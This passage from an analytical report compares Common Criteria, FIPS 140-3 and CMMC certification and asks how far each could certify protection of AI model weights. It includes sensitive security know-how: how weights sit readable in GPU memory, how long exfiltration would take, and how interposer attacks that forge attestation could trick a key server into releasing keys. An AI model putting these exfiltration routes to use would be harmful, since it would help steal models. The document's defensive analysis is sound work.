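The official documents also conflict on whether users can be trusted. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US certification scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), describes "a relatively benign environment" but adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the security controls. That is hard to reconcile with the other document's assumption that users cooperate. A buyer worried about dishonest employees would have found conflicting information about whether the certificate covered that threat.

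The evaluation was still substantive. SAIC's evaluators installed Windows in five configurations and ran all of Microsoft's automated tests on each. They then wrote their own tests, partly for areas they thought Microsoft had covered poorly.

### Shapiro's criticism and the replies

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, who researched secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, accepted that Windows met the profile's requirements but criticized the requirements themselves. He said the profile in effect told customers not to connect the computer to the internet, use e-mail, or install software from a developer they did not fully trust. He argued that a higher EAL would not have helped, because it would only have given customers more confidence that Windows met an inadequate standard.

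Shapiro conceded that commercial Unix-based systems were no better, and that this was the most complete profile then available for operating systems. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, disputed the second point. There was a stricter profile, carried over from the Orange Book's B1 class, but Jarvis thought Microsoft had no hope of meeting it. If so, Microsoft could realistically choose only the weaker one.

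Shapiro's criticism of EAL4 itself was weaker. He wrote that it did not require evaluators to examine the software at all. Jarvis correctly replied, quoting the evaluation manual, that evaluators must study a subset of the code and keep sampling if the first sample raises concerns.

A profile only sets a minimum, so a vendor may aim higher. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 against a profile set at EAL3. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), the Security Target added to the profile and raised its requirements to reach EAL4. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a 2002 mailing-list discussion, Shapiro called the mismatch a contradiction when another participant asked about it, and guessed that Microsoft had added just enough to the profile to make a minimal EAL4 result possible. Reaching EAL4 did not remove the assumptions about users and networks.

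The main defense of the certificate was that its documents stated its limits openly. Jarvis replied to Shapiro that nobody had claimed the profile was enough for a computer on the internet. Anyone could read the Security Target, and Common Criteria was not to blame if buyers compared products by EAL alone. Redmond Channel Partner found the environment clearly specified and said the certificate made Windows 2000 "securable", not secure. An owner who changed the evaluated configuration could no longer claim that the system met the level. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification cautioned that certified products may still have vulnerabilities.

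This defense is convincing about honesty, since the certification documents hid nothing important and Shapiro took his strongest evidence from the profile itself. But buyers would have had to read a 121-page Security Target and understand what "A.PEER" meant for their network, which is a lot to expect. Microsoft's press release stressed real-world scenarios but didn't mention the assumptions that users were cooperative and that every connected system was under the same management.

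Whether the scope was adequate depended on the customer. It suited a closed office network run by one competent team, where users might at worst snoop on a colleague's files, but not a company that used e-mail and the web and had to worry about criminals. Microsoft was selling Windows 2000 to both kinds of customer. The debate did not quickly change the practice. Later Windows products received certificates under the same profile, and TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) was still pointing out that the profile mattered more than the EAL.

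### The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory

The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays its fee, so a laboratory that objects to a weak scope may lose the next contract to a more accommodating competitor.

An evaluator can have close ties to the vendor it assesses, as SAIC did with Microsoft in the Windows case. According to Microsoft, SAIC had already evaluated Windows NT 4.0 and SQL Server 2000 under the Orange Book. The title page of the Windows Security Target also lists SAIC as the firm that prepared the document for Microsoft, so the same company wrote up the claims and tested them. The title page does not show whether separate teams did the two jobs.

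In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, criticized having vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Under the Orange Book, the NSA had evaluated products on behalf of the government that would use them. Anderson argued that vendors who paid for evaluations had a reason to look for a laboratory that would ask fewer questions, charge less or finish sooner. The threat of losing a license, which governments hoped would keep laboratories strict, does little about scope, because a laboratory breaks no rule when it accepts a narrow Security Target.

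Common Criteria does have checks on laboratories. In each country that issues certificates, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before approving a certificate. For Windows 2000, the US certification body, NIAP, used validators from the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit, who attended the evaluators' meetings and reviewed successive drafts of the Security Target, the test plans and the results. Laboratories also need accreditation, which in the United States comes from a program at NIST. The countries that issue certificates periodically review one another's schemes, partly by following real evaluations.

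Two decisions in the appendix to NIAP's report are examples of these checks. The NSA's profile included two ways for an administrator to find important events in a security log: record everything and search it later, or record only selected types of event. Windows offered only the first. Microsoft and SAIC argued that Windows should not need both, and NIAP agreed, for reasons that seem reasonable. It said that either was meant to be enough, but that the standard format provided no way to write "or".

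The other decision, which is more troubling, concerned the profile's requirement that the product test whether the hardware beneath it worked correctly. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this did not apply because their target of evaluation included the hardware, so there was nothing beneath it to test. NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion" and treated the requirement as satisfied. A wider boundary usually gives evaluators more to examine, but here it also removed a requirement.

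NIAP, to its credit, published both decisions, so outsiders can judge them. Still, the laboratory took the vendor's side both times, and the validators were the only ones in the process with a reason to resist. The checks make it hard for a laboratory to skip required work, but they seem much less effective at getting anyone to ask whether the Security Target includes the attackers that customers actually face.

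### From levels to common profiles

A Protection Profile written by someone other than the vendor can keep the vendor from quietly dropping difficult requirements, because it fixes the threats, assumptions and functions for a whole class of products. But it helps only if it describes the conditions in which customers use the product, and if vendors can't choose an easier profile. The weakest assumptions for Windows 2000, for example, came from its Protection Profile.

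NIAP went furthest in this direction. Starting around 2010, it replaced EALs with approved profiles for each type of product, and it now accepts only products that match one of them. *common criteria certificates*, the testing laboratory atsec's list of its own work, lists Apple's macOS 26, which NIAP certified in July 2026, with just "PP", for Protection Profile, where an EAL would once have appeared.

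The governments that recognize one another's certificates then narrowed what they accept. Their May 2000 arrangement covered evaluations up to EAL4, as Shapiro explained in *Windows 2000 declared secure*. A new arrangement replaced it in September 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, members now recognize certificates that strictly follow a "collaborative" Protection Profile. For other certificates, they recognize only the assurance requirements up to EAL2 and those for fixing flaws, so they don't have to accept the deeper parts of another country's EAL4 evaluation.

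The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* explains the change. The committee wanted to raise the general security of ordinary commercial products without seriously affecting their price or delaying their sale, and it wanted results that buyers could compare and other laboratories could reproduce. According to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, groups of vendors, laboratories, governments and academics write the collaborative profiles. In 2017, the members also began a trial of "exact conformance", under which a vendor must claim every requirement in the profile and can add only the options it permits.

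Buyers can now compare certificates. Two firewalls certified under the same version of a profile were evaluated against the same core requirements, so a buyer no longer has to search two long documents for a missing threat. Evaluations also became shorter, though there is no good like-for-like measure. Windows 2000 received its certificate 32 months after it went on sale, and macOS 26 about ten months after its release, but these gaps include any delay before the evaluation began.

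Evaluations became shallower as a result. The collaborative profile for network devices, for example, requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis, and evaluators using it do not get the source code. In an EAL4 evaluation of the same device under the old system, the evaluator would have examined some of the code and assumed a stronger attacker. Exact conformance also prevents a vendor from getting an evaluation of any security feature that the profile does not cover.

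Common profiles move the decision about scope from a single vendor to a committee, which is an improvement because the committee works in the open and its choices bind everyone. But vendors also sit on the committee, and they all want requirements they can meet at a tolerable cost. This compromise is sensible for office equipment, but for a product that a hostile state will attack, it gives up the most important part of the evaluation.

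The arrangement is still growing, mostly by adding countries that accept certificates without issuing them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reported 36 participating countries in August 2025, and the five newest had all joined on that basis. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand from vendors or buyers.

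The EU's scheme, EUCC, still uses EALs, and atsec lists an EAL3+ certificate from September 2026 for a Nokia network device. Buyers in 2026 therefore see two kinds of Common Criteria certificate. A US certificate shows that a product met a common list of requirements, usually after a fairly shallow examination, while a European one may reflect a much deeper examination of claims that the vendor chose.

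### A certificate for the storage cluster alone

An AI developer could narrow the scope of a RAND-level certificate in the same way. Suppose a developer declares only the servers that store its weights, and an auditor finds that they meet SL4. The certificate would not cover the researchers' machines, staff laptops, or the partner companies that run the model for customers.

The auditor's finding could be correct, but the scope would still fail the test because the weights do not stay in the storage cluster. Serving customers requires loading them onto the machines that run the model, some of which are in a partner's data center. Researchers may also load them onto other machines for experiments. RAND warned that one poorly protected copy undoes the protection of the rest.

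The scope also leaves out relevant attackers. RAND's OC3 class includes employees with real access, and SL4 has to stop them as well as stronger outside attackers. If the developer assumes that everyone with a valid login cooperates, as the NSA's profile did, a bribed employee who copies the weights has violated an assumption rather than defeated the certified system. With an equivalent of A.PEER, the developer would also assume that its partners' security matched its own, and nobody would check.

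Each exclusion could be legitimate under conditions that an auditor would have to verify.

| Left out of scope | When this would be legitimate |
|---|---|
| Research machines | Researchers can do their work without those machines ever holding usable weights |
| Partners that run the model | No partner holds a copy, or an auditor has examined every partner that does against the same level |
| Staff laptops | No laptop can store the weights, and an attacker who controls one can't use its access to extract them |

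The boundary has to include every system that holds the weights and every system that can cause their release. An administrator's laptop can belong to the second group, because the administrator may use it to change who has access to the cluster, and an attacker who controls it could do the same. Laptops are the easiest systems to misjudge, because few could hold a model that takes up terabytes, so a developer can plausibly argue that they have nothing to do with storing weights. CMMC has its own rules for deciding which of a contractor's systems count, but Common Criteria leaves the decision to whoever writes the Security Target or Protection Profile.

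A certificate for the storage cluster could be useful if it named the cluster and listed the assumptions. An auditor of the whole company could rely on it for the cluster and spend their time on the partners and the research machines. It would be misleading only if the developer presented it as covering the whole company.

A common profile for protecting weights would stop each developer from choosing its own threats and assumptions. The profile would have to cover the attackers in RAND's definitions, since one written for cooperative users would repeat the mistake made with Windows 2000. Who sits on the committee that writes it would matter even more than it does for firewalls. There are only a few frontier developers, and if they wrote it together, each could press for the exclusion that suited it.

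## What a FIPS 140-3 level protects, and why model weights fall outside it

FIPS 140-3 leaves vendors less freedom than Common Criteria does. The vendor chooses a module's boundary, but the standard sets what the module must do inside it. This works well for an encryption key, which is tiny and never needs to leave the module. But model weights are enormous, and a developer has to decrypt them to use them.

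### The module and its boundary

A module's boundary encloses the parts that perform encryption, digital signatures, key generation and similar functions. For a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them on request, the boundary is often the metal case. A module's boundary can also be the edge of a chip or, for software, a set of program files. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, lists five types of module: hardware, firmware, software and two kinds of hybrid.

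A module's boundary can be very small. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025), a log of changes to the program's official guidance, lists rulings on modules that occupy only part of a chip, on components a vendor may exclude, and on modules embedded in other modules. A server that contains a validated module may therefore consist almost entirely of parts that no laboratory examined.

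Inside the boundary, the standard protects what it calls sensitive security parameters. These include critical and public parameters, according to atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020). Critical parameters are secrets such as private keys and passwords. Anyone may know public parameters, such as public keys, but an attacker must not be able to change them. The standard also has rules for how these parameters enter and leave the module and how the module erases them.

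The module encrypts or decrypts a customer's data and returns the result. Model weights are data of this kind, so the rules that keep a key inside the module don't apply to them.

### Four levels and eleven areas

The four levels date from the first version of the standard in 1994. According to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, the original working group wanted to cover everything from low-value administrative data to data that protects lives, and every setting from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The detailed requirements now come from the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published a third edition, which keeps the four levels.

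Every level requires at least one approved algorithm. The levels differ most in the following respects.

| Level | Physical protection | Who may use the module | How secret keys enter and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No authentication required | People may enter them in readable form |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as broken seals | Users prove that they hold a role, such as administrator | As at Level 1 |
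| 3 | A strong enclosure; the module erases its keys if someone opens a cover | Each user proves their own identity | Only encrypted, over a trusted channel, or split among several people |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys | As at Level 3, with more than one form of proof | As at Level 3 |

Attackers can sometimes make a chip malfunction and reveal secrets by heating it, cooling it or disturbing its power supply. A Level 3 module must either have a built-in response to abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests under those conditions. A Level 4 module must have the built-in response and also protect against deliberately induced faults. SafeLogic, which sells validated encryption software, describes Level 4 modules as useful in physically unprotected environments, where their extra cost makes most sense.

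Scrutiny also increases with each level. An overview by atsec (2019) lists functional testing at the lower levels and more detailed, low-level testing at the higher levels. The top level also requires documentation of the conditions that must hold before and after each component runs. FIPS therefore bundles features with assurance, as the Orange Book did. This causes less trouble for FIPS because all cryptographic modules do similar work, so a requirement that suits one usually suits the others.

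The laboratory rates the module separately in eleven areas:

- module specification
- interfaces
- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
- operating environment
- physical security
- non-invasive security (resistance to attacks that read a device's emissions without opening it)
- management of sensitive security parameters
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance
- mitigation of other attacks

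The overall level is the lowest rating in any area that applies. A module that earns Level 4 for physical security, Level 2 for authentication and Level 3 everywhere else is Level 2 overall. This is a good rule for any graded certificate, because a vendor can't make up for weak authentication with stronger physical security. A buyer who cares most about physical attacks can still look up the physical security rating.

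Areas that don't apply to a module are left out when its overall level is calculated. A pure software module has no physical security rating, since it has no physical form of its own, and can reach at most Level 2 overall. In practice, most software modules stop at Level 1, including Dell's BSAFE Crypto Module for Java, a library that programmers build into their applications. Corsec notes that hybrid modules, which combine software with dedicated hardware, were limited to Level 1 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, but that FIPS 140-3 removed this limit. NIST was due to retire FIPS 140-2 fully in September 2026.

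### What the laboratory does not test

A FIPS level is defined by a list of requirements, not by an attacker. The laboratory checks the module against that list, which NIST calls compliance or conformance testing, and does nothing like the Common Criteria vulnerability analysis. Level 4 is harder to break than Level 1, but neither is defined by an attacker's budget, team size or length of attack that could be compared with RAND's.

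NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the adversaries it had in mind. These fall roughly within RAND's OC1 to OC3. NIST does not mention states. It also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and makes the operator responsible for judging whether the protection is enough.

Non-invasive attacks are a particular gap. NIST describes requirements against them as the main change in FIPS 140-3, but it reserved the test metrics for a separate publication and did not supply them with the standard. In May 2021 it added guidance telling vendors to describe such defenses under "mitigation of other attacks" until the metrics exist, and the log, which runs to September 2025, lists no later revision of that guidance. EUCLEAK was a non-invasive attack, and Yubico's list of affected products included FIPS-validated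 versions of its keys.

The certificate also does not cover the application that calls the module, the network around it, the people with permission to use it, or the data after decryption. A weakness in any of these can defeat a sound module. Around 2010, researchers unlocked validated USB drives by attacking the password software on the computer. A module can check a user's credentials, but this check does not detect whether a bribed employee is using them.

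### A 32-byte key and a terabyte of weights

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long. An HSM can generate it, use it for years and erase it without releasing it. Programs send data to the HSM and get back the encrypted or decrypted result. No attacker on RAND's scale could guess the key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of the key. A second difficulty is where the weights are used. An HSM does a key's encryption internally, but inference, the calculation that turns a user's question into an answer, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators. An H100, the NVIDIA GPU that many AI companies bought in large numbers, typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 13 of them.

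The developer can't avoid this by leaving the weights encrypted and having the HSM decrypt each part as needed. An HSM that decrypted 100 megabytes a second would need nearly three hours to get through the terabyte. A model that uses all its weights for every token would therefore take that long to produce each fragment of a word. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size.

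So the developer normally encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts that key with a master key in the HSM. A server starts the model in the following stages.

| Stage | Where the weights are | State of the weights | What a FIPS validation can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Disks | Encrypted | The master key in the HSM |
| Key release | Disks | Encrypted | The HSM's decryption of the data key, which it then sends to the server |
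| Decryption | The server's main memory | Encrypted, then readable | The encryption library, until it returns the readable weights |
| Loading | The connection from the server to the GPUs | Readable | Nothing |
| Inference | GPU memory | Readable for as long as the model runs | Nothing |

FIPS protection of the weights ends in the third row. The master key has stayed in the HSM, which is what the certificate covers. The data key has left the HSM because the server's processor can decrypt a terabyte in minutes and the HSM can't. The weights then stay unencrypted in memory, often for weeks, because a company that serves customers keeps its model loaded.

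An attacker who controls the server at that point has no reason to attack the HSM or the encryption. Copying the terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection takes a little over 13 minutes. RAND warns that a thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still get a model that performs decently, which could halve the time. The HSM's tamper response would not help either. If someone broke into the case and the HSM erased the master key, the encrypted files on disk would become useless, but the readable copy in GPU memory would be unaffected.

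Some of the certified parts may also be weaker than the HSM. If the HSM is validated at Level 3 and the encryption library on the server at Level 1, the data key is in the Level 1 module whenever it is in use. A developer could truthfully report that it uses a Level 3 HSM, but the key that directly decrypts the weights would have no physical protection beyond the server's own.

### Confidential computing

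The best answer to this problem is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted where an ordinary server would leave it readable. Programs run inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), early versions protected calculations in the main processor and encrypted the data in system memory. NVIDIA extended the protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

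*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the extension works. The main processor runs the developer's software in a protected virtual machine, which agrees on a shared key with the GPU. To load weights, the software encrypts them and places them in a buffer that both sides can reach. The GPU then fetches them and decrypts them into its own protected memory. Each message uses a different starting value, so identical data looks different every time and the GPU rejects a message that an attacker records and resends. The GPU also disables its debugging port and blocks other routes a technician could normally use to read its memory.

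Before any of this, the user can demand *attestation*, a signed report that the hardware is genuine and runs the expected firmware. A developer can configure its key server to release the data key only to a machine that supplies a valid report. A cloud provider's administrator could then start or stop the machine but should not be able to read the weights.

Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, points out that the H100 still processes data in plaintext and does not encrypt its on-card memory. But that memory is much harder to tap than memory on a removable card, because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor. On the newer RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips.

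When eight Hopper GPUs work together in the protected mode, NVIDIA leaves the links between them unencrypted to improve performance. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links. In ordinary use they mostly carry intermediate results, but software can also copy weights across them.

Confidential computing on GPUs has become much more practical since mid-2024, when RAND called it "still nascent and not production-ready", although its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was a strategic next step. NVIDIA now offers it across up to eight Blackwell GPUs and reports up to 98 percent of normal inference speed. Although this is the seller's own figure, it weakens the argument that protecting weights in use would slow inference too much.

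Parts of this hardware also have FIPS validations, including one for the H100 announced in Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. A validation covers the cryptographic functions inside the declared boundary, which may enclose only part of a chip, so a buyer has to check the module's security policy to see which part. Even if the boundary enclosed the whole GPU, the weights would not be sensitive security parameters. The laboratory would have tested whether the GPU encrypts correctly, but not whether the weights can leak through the inference software.

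### How attackers get around it

Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system is meant to protect against basic physical attacks but not "sophisticated physical attacks." Their example of a basic attack uses an interposer, a device that an attacker inserts between two components to record the traffic. They want an attacker to learn nothing from an interposer on the main processor's memory.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to record traffic to current DDR5 server memory. They built the interposer from parts costing less than $1,000. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text each time, so the researchers could work out secrets by comparing recordings. They recovered the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports, which an attacker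 can use to forge a report that a protected machine is running. They showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs. The same month, another team published Battering RAM, an attack on older DDR4 memory with an interposer that cost about $50.

A forged report is a greater threat to model weights than a leak from one machine. A dishonest technician at a partner's data center could forge a report for an unprotected server, and the developer's key server would then send that server the data key. The parts fit within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, but the attack also requires skill and physical access that this class lacks. A state that recruits someone at the data center could supply both.

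Intel and AMD answer that they don't promise their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. That is fair to customers who read the documentation, but it leaves nobody responsible, because NVIDIA relies on the processor makers to encrypt the main memory, and the processor makers assume that someone guards the building.

Some attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, which researchers at the German center CISPA disclosed in January 2026, let a malicious administrator of the host machine tamper with programs inside protected virtual machines on AMD processors, and AMD issued fixes. Flaws like this are a reason to check that a machine has the latest updates, which attestation can help with unless someone has forged it.

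The protected environment also contains the developer's own software, which handles the weights in unencrypted form. Encrypting the environment does not stop an outsider who exploits a flaw in that software, or an employee who adds a few lines that send the weights out. If the developer had approved the altered program, attestation would confirm that the machine was running it. RAND therefore attaches conditions to confidential computing at SL4. The environment must generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights, run only audited and signed code, and output nothing except the model's responses. It must also resist physical attack, which GPU versions did not do in 2024, according to RAND. A developer that only turns on confidential computing meets few of these conditions.

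RAND's proposal for SL5 is closer to putting the model inside the FIPS boundary. It describes an HSM variant that would store the weights themselves, allow only inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It would be difficult to build because, as in the example above, the protected box would have to contain at least 13 fast GPUs and their cooling instead of a small chip.

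The report also says the enclosure of this device should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". The standard has only four levels, so RAND probably meant Level 4. RAND sensibly adds that conformity may not be enough and recommends consulting national security agencies.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the state that helps write the standard

Advice from a security agency can weaken security. In 2006, NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers, which cryptographic modules need to make keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was slow and had an odd design. Many cryptographers now believe the NSA built a backdoor into it.

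The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, published in the standard. Its internal state is a secret number *s*. To produce output, it multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the resulting point's *x*-coordinate. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the *x*-coordinate of that point as its new state.

Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They see one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out, which gives them the point *sQ* among the candidates. They multiply it by *d*:

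*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state, so anyone who computes it can predict every number the generator produces from then on, including the keys. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is infeasible, but whoever chose the two points could have chosen *d* first and used it to calculate one from the other.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this possibility at a conference in 2007. NIST kept the generator on its approved list. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its sole editor. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in RSA's BSAFE product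 line, which now belongs to Dell. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

The validation program made the suspected backdoor harder to remove. The standard let implementers remove it by generating their own points, but Steve Marquess of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, wrote in December 2013 that the program had confirmed that a validated module had to use the published ones. He also disclosed that OpenSSL's version of the generator had a bug that made it fail in normal use, and that validation testing had not caught it.

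Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows *d*, so the backdoor remains unproven, though strongly suspected. Others could exploit the generator too. In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewall software. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced that *Q* with a different one. Whoever chose the replacement could probably decrypt customers' private traffic. Even an American developer that trusts the NSA completely would therefore have reason to avoid the generator, because another state could exploit it with a similarly small change.

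Approved algorithms deserve more trust when outsiders could examine them fully than when they have unexplained components. AES, the usual method for encrypting stored weights, came out of an open international competition, and cryptographers have failed to break it in more than 25 years. A FIPS certificate doesn't show which kind of algorithm a module uses. In 2010, a module with Dual_EC_DRBG could hold a valid certificate at any level, and a stronger enclosure would not have made its keys harder to predict. An auditor who certifies protection against states at SL4 or SL5 would have to review the choice of algorithms separately.

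### Certifying the key storage

A FIPS certificate is still useful for auditing how a developer protects the keys to encrypted weights. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024 guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in an HSM. RAND requires a key management system from SL2 upward. A Level 3 certificate for the HSM is good evidence that the keys are not stored in an ordinary file, that each administrator has to log in individually, and that opening the case erases the keys. An auditor could accept the certificate as evidence for the exact HSM model and version it lists.

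The auditor would then need to find out who can make the HSM release a data key. If a single employee can do so from a laptop, the Level 3 enclosure adds little, because a thief would steal the employee's login instead. Requiring two people to approve each release, and sending the key only to machines with valid attestation, would make the HSM harder to bypass. The developer could then accurately claim that a Level 3 module protects the keys to its stored weights, but it would need other evidence that the copies in use are protected.

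## How CMMC certifies an organization, and why five levels became three

A laboratory can test a firewall or a cryptographic module but not a whole company, so CMMC assessors review the contractor's documents, interview its staff and test some of its systems. Their findings describe the company at the time of the assessment, and its staff and network may change the following week.

| | Certifying a product | Certifying an organization |
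|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | One exact version, which the vendor can freeze | People, sites, procedures and systems, which change daily |
| How they examine it | They test identical samples and can destroy some | They sample documents, interviews and systems |
| What the certificate covers | Every copy of that version | One company, or part of one, as it was at the time |
| What makes it outdated | A new attack | A new attack, or a change in the company |

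An assessor who checks only a sample can miss failures. Suppose a company's policy is to close the accounts of people who leave. If 40 people left last year and one still has a working account, an assessor who checks ten departures has a 75 percent chance of missing it.

The security of model weights depends mostly on a company's practices, such as who can read the weights, how many people must approve the release of a key, how quickly former employees lose access, and whether anyone checks the technicians at a partner's data center. Products such as HSMs and encryption libraries matter only as part of those practices. CMMC handles this combination of practices and products well because it requires contractors to use FIPS-validated cryptography to protect the confidentiality of CUI. An assessor can therefore rely on the cryptographic module's certificate and concentrate on where the company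 uses the module and who controls it.

### Version 1.0 and "process maturity"

Before CMMC, the US Department of Defense relied on contractors' own statements that they met SP 800-171, according to the department's final rule for the current program, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, traces CMMC to a 2019 finding by the department's inspector general that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently.

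The first version of CMMC, released in early 2020, had five levels. The table is based on the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2020). An "advanced persistent threat" is a skilled, well-resourced attacker, typically a state, that keeps trying for a long time.

| Level | Purpose | Practices in total | New practices (from outside NIST's lists) | Process maturity |
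|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protect ordinary contract information | 17 | 17 (0) | Not assessed |
| 2 | Transition toward protecting CUI | 72 | 55 (7) | A policy and written procedures |
| 3 | Protect CUI | 130 | 58 (13) | A plan with resources behind it |
| 4 | Protect CUI and reduce the risk from advanced persistent threats | 156 | 26 (15) | Regular reviews of whether the practices work |
| 5 | Same as Level 4 | 171 | 15 (11) | One improved approach across the whole company |

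A practice was a security measure the company took, such as limiting failed logon attempts. Process maturity was meant to measure how firmly the company had made its practices a habit. The department argued that deeply ingrained practices are more likely to continue under stress and to produce consistent results.

The process requirements applied to each of 17 areas, such as access control and incident response. At Level 3, a contractor therefore had to show a policy, written procedures and a plan for every area. This added 51 items to the 130 practices, although one document could cover several items. A contractor's level was the lower of its results for practices and processes, so one that carried out all 130 practices but had no plans would have been certified at Level 2.

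### What the department removed in 2021

In March 2021 the department began an internal review, informed by more than 850 public comments. GAO reports that contractors had objected to the program's complexity, number of requirements and cost, especially the cost of outside assessments. Many of the objections came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers.

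The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) announced the result that November. The department dropped Levels 2 and 4, all the maturity processes and all the practices unique to CMMC. Old Level 1 stayed as it was, old Level 3 became the basis of new Level 2, and old Level 5 the basis of new Level 3. The department said it wanted to streamline the program. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Department of Defense Introduces Revamped Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (2021), noted that the changes also brought CMMC closer to other federal security frameworks.

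Few people seem to have regretted the loss of the two levels. In *Announcing CMMC 2.0 and The Way Forward* (2021), The Net Effect joked that their removal mattered mainly to whoever had to renumber the practices. It did regret losing the practices unique to CMMC, most of which it thought good enough to belong in SP 800-171, and it considered the end of the maturity processes a much bigger change.

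An AI developer would need some of the discarded practices. Old Level 3 required a security assessment of risky software that a company had written for its own use. At an AI developer, such software handles the weights every day. Old Level 4 required periodic red teaming, in which people play the attacker to test the defenses. Other discarded practices, such as regularly testing backups, do more against sabotage and ransomware than against theft.

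The maturity processes are harder to judge. The law firm Wiley's *DOD Suspends CMMC Version 1.0 and Charts a New Course* counts them among the controversial parts of the program. The controversy is understandable, because a company can write 17 plans without becoming more secure, and an assessor has no objective way to tell whether it has "optimized" its approach. But the processes addressed a real weakness of certifying organizations. If only one administrator knows how to review the logs, the company may pass its assessment and then stop reviewing them when she leaves. The current program still requires an up-to-date security plan and a yearly statement from a senior official that the company complies, but neither shows whether the work would continue after a change of staff.

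Removing Levels 2 and 4 was the right decision. A level is useful only if some buyer requires it and its requirements differ enough from those of the adjacent levels. Old Level 2 wasn't required for any type of government information, and the department described it as a "transition step". A contractor on its way to Level 3 could have tracked its progress without paying for a certificate. Old Level 4 had the same stated purpose as Level 5 and only 15 fewer practices. Reed Smith's *CMMC 2 is essentially more flexible version of CMMC 1* (2021), another law firm's analysis, describes both dropped levels as stepping stones.

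A scheme can also have too few levels. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) draws lessons from CMMC for government purchases of AI. He criticizes guidance from the White House budget office that sets the same minimum requirements for an AI-guided missile as for an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line, because he thinks the missile needs more.

RAND's scale also has five levels, and some may not be worth certifying. Few customers would value a certificate showing that a frontier developer had achieved SL1. Google DeepMind's recommendations run from "2+" to 4, which suggests that at least one developer saw no use for the lowest level but wanted an extra one between SL2 and SL3. SL3 and SL4 are different enough to keep separate, since RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4.

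### The three present levels

*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the current rule in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the following levels.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor or a C3PAO, depending on the contract, every three years |
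| 3 | CUI that needs the most protection | The same 110, plus 24 | DIBCAC, every three years, after a C3PAO has certified Level 2 |

The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the next phase of the program in July 2026. According to the department's *About CMMC*, contracts may currently require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

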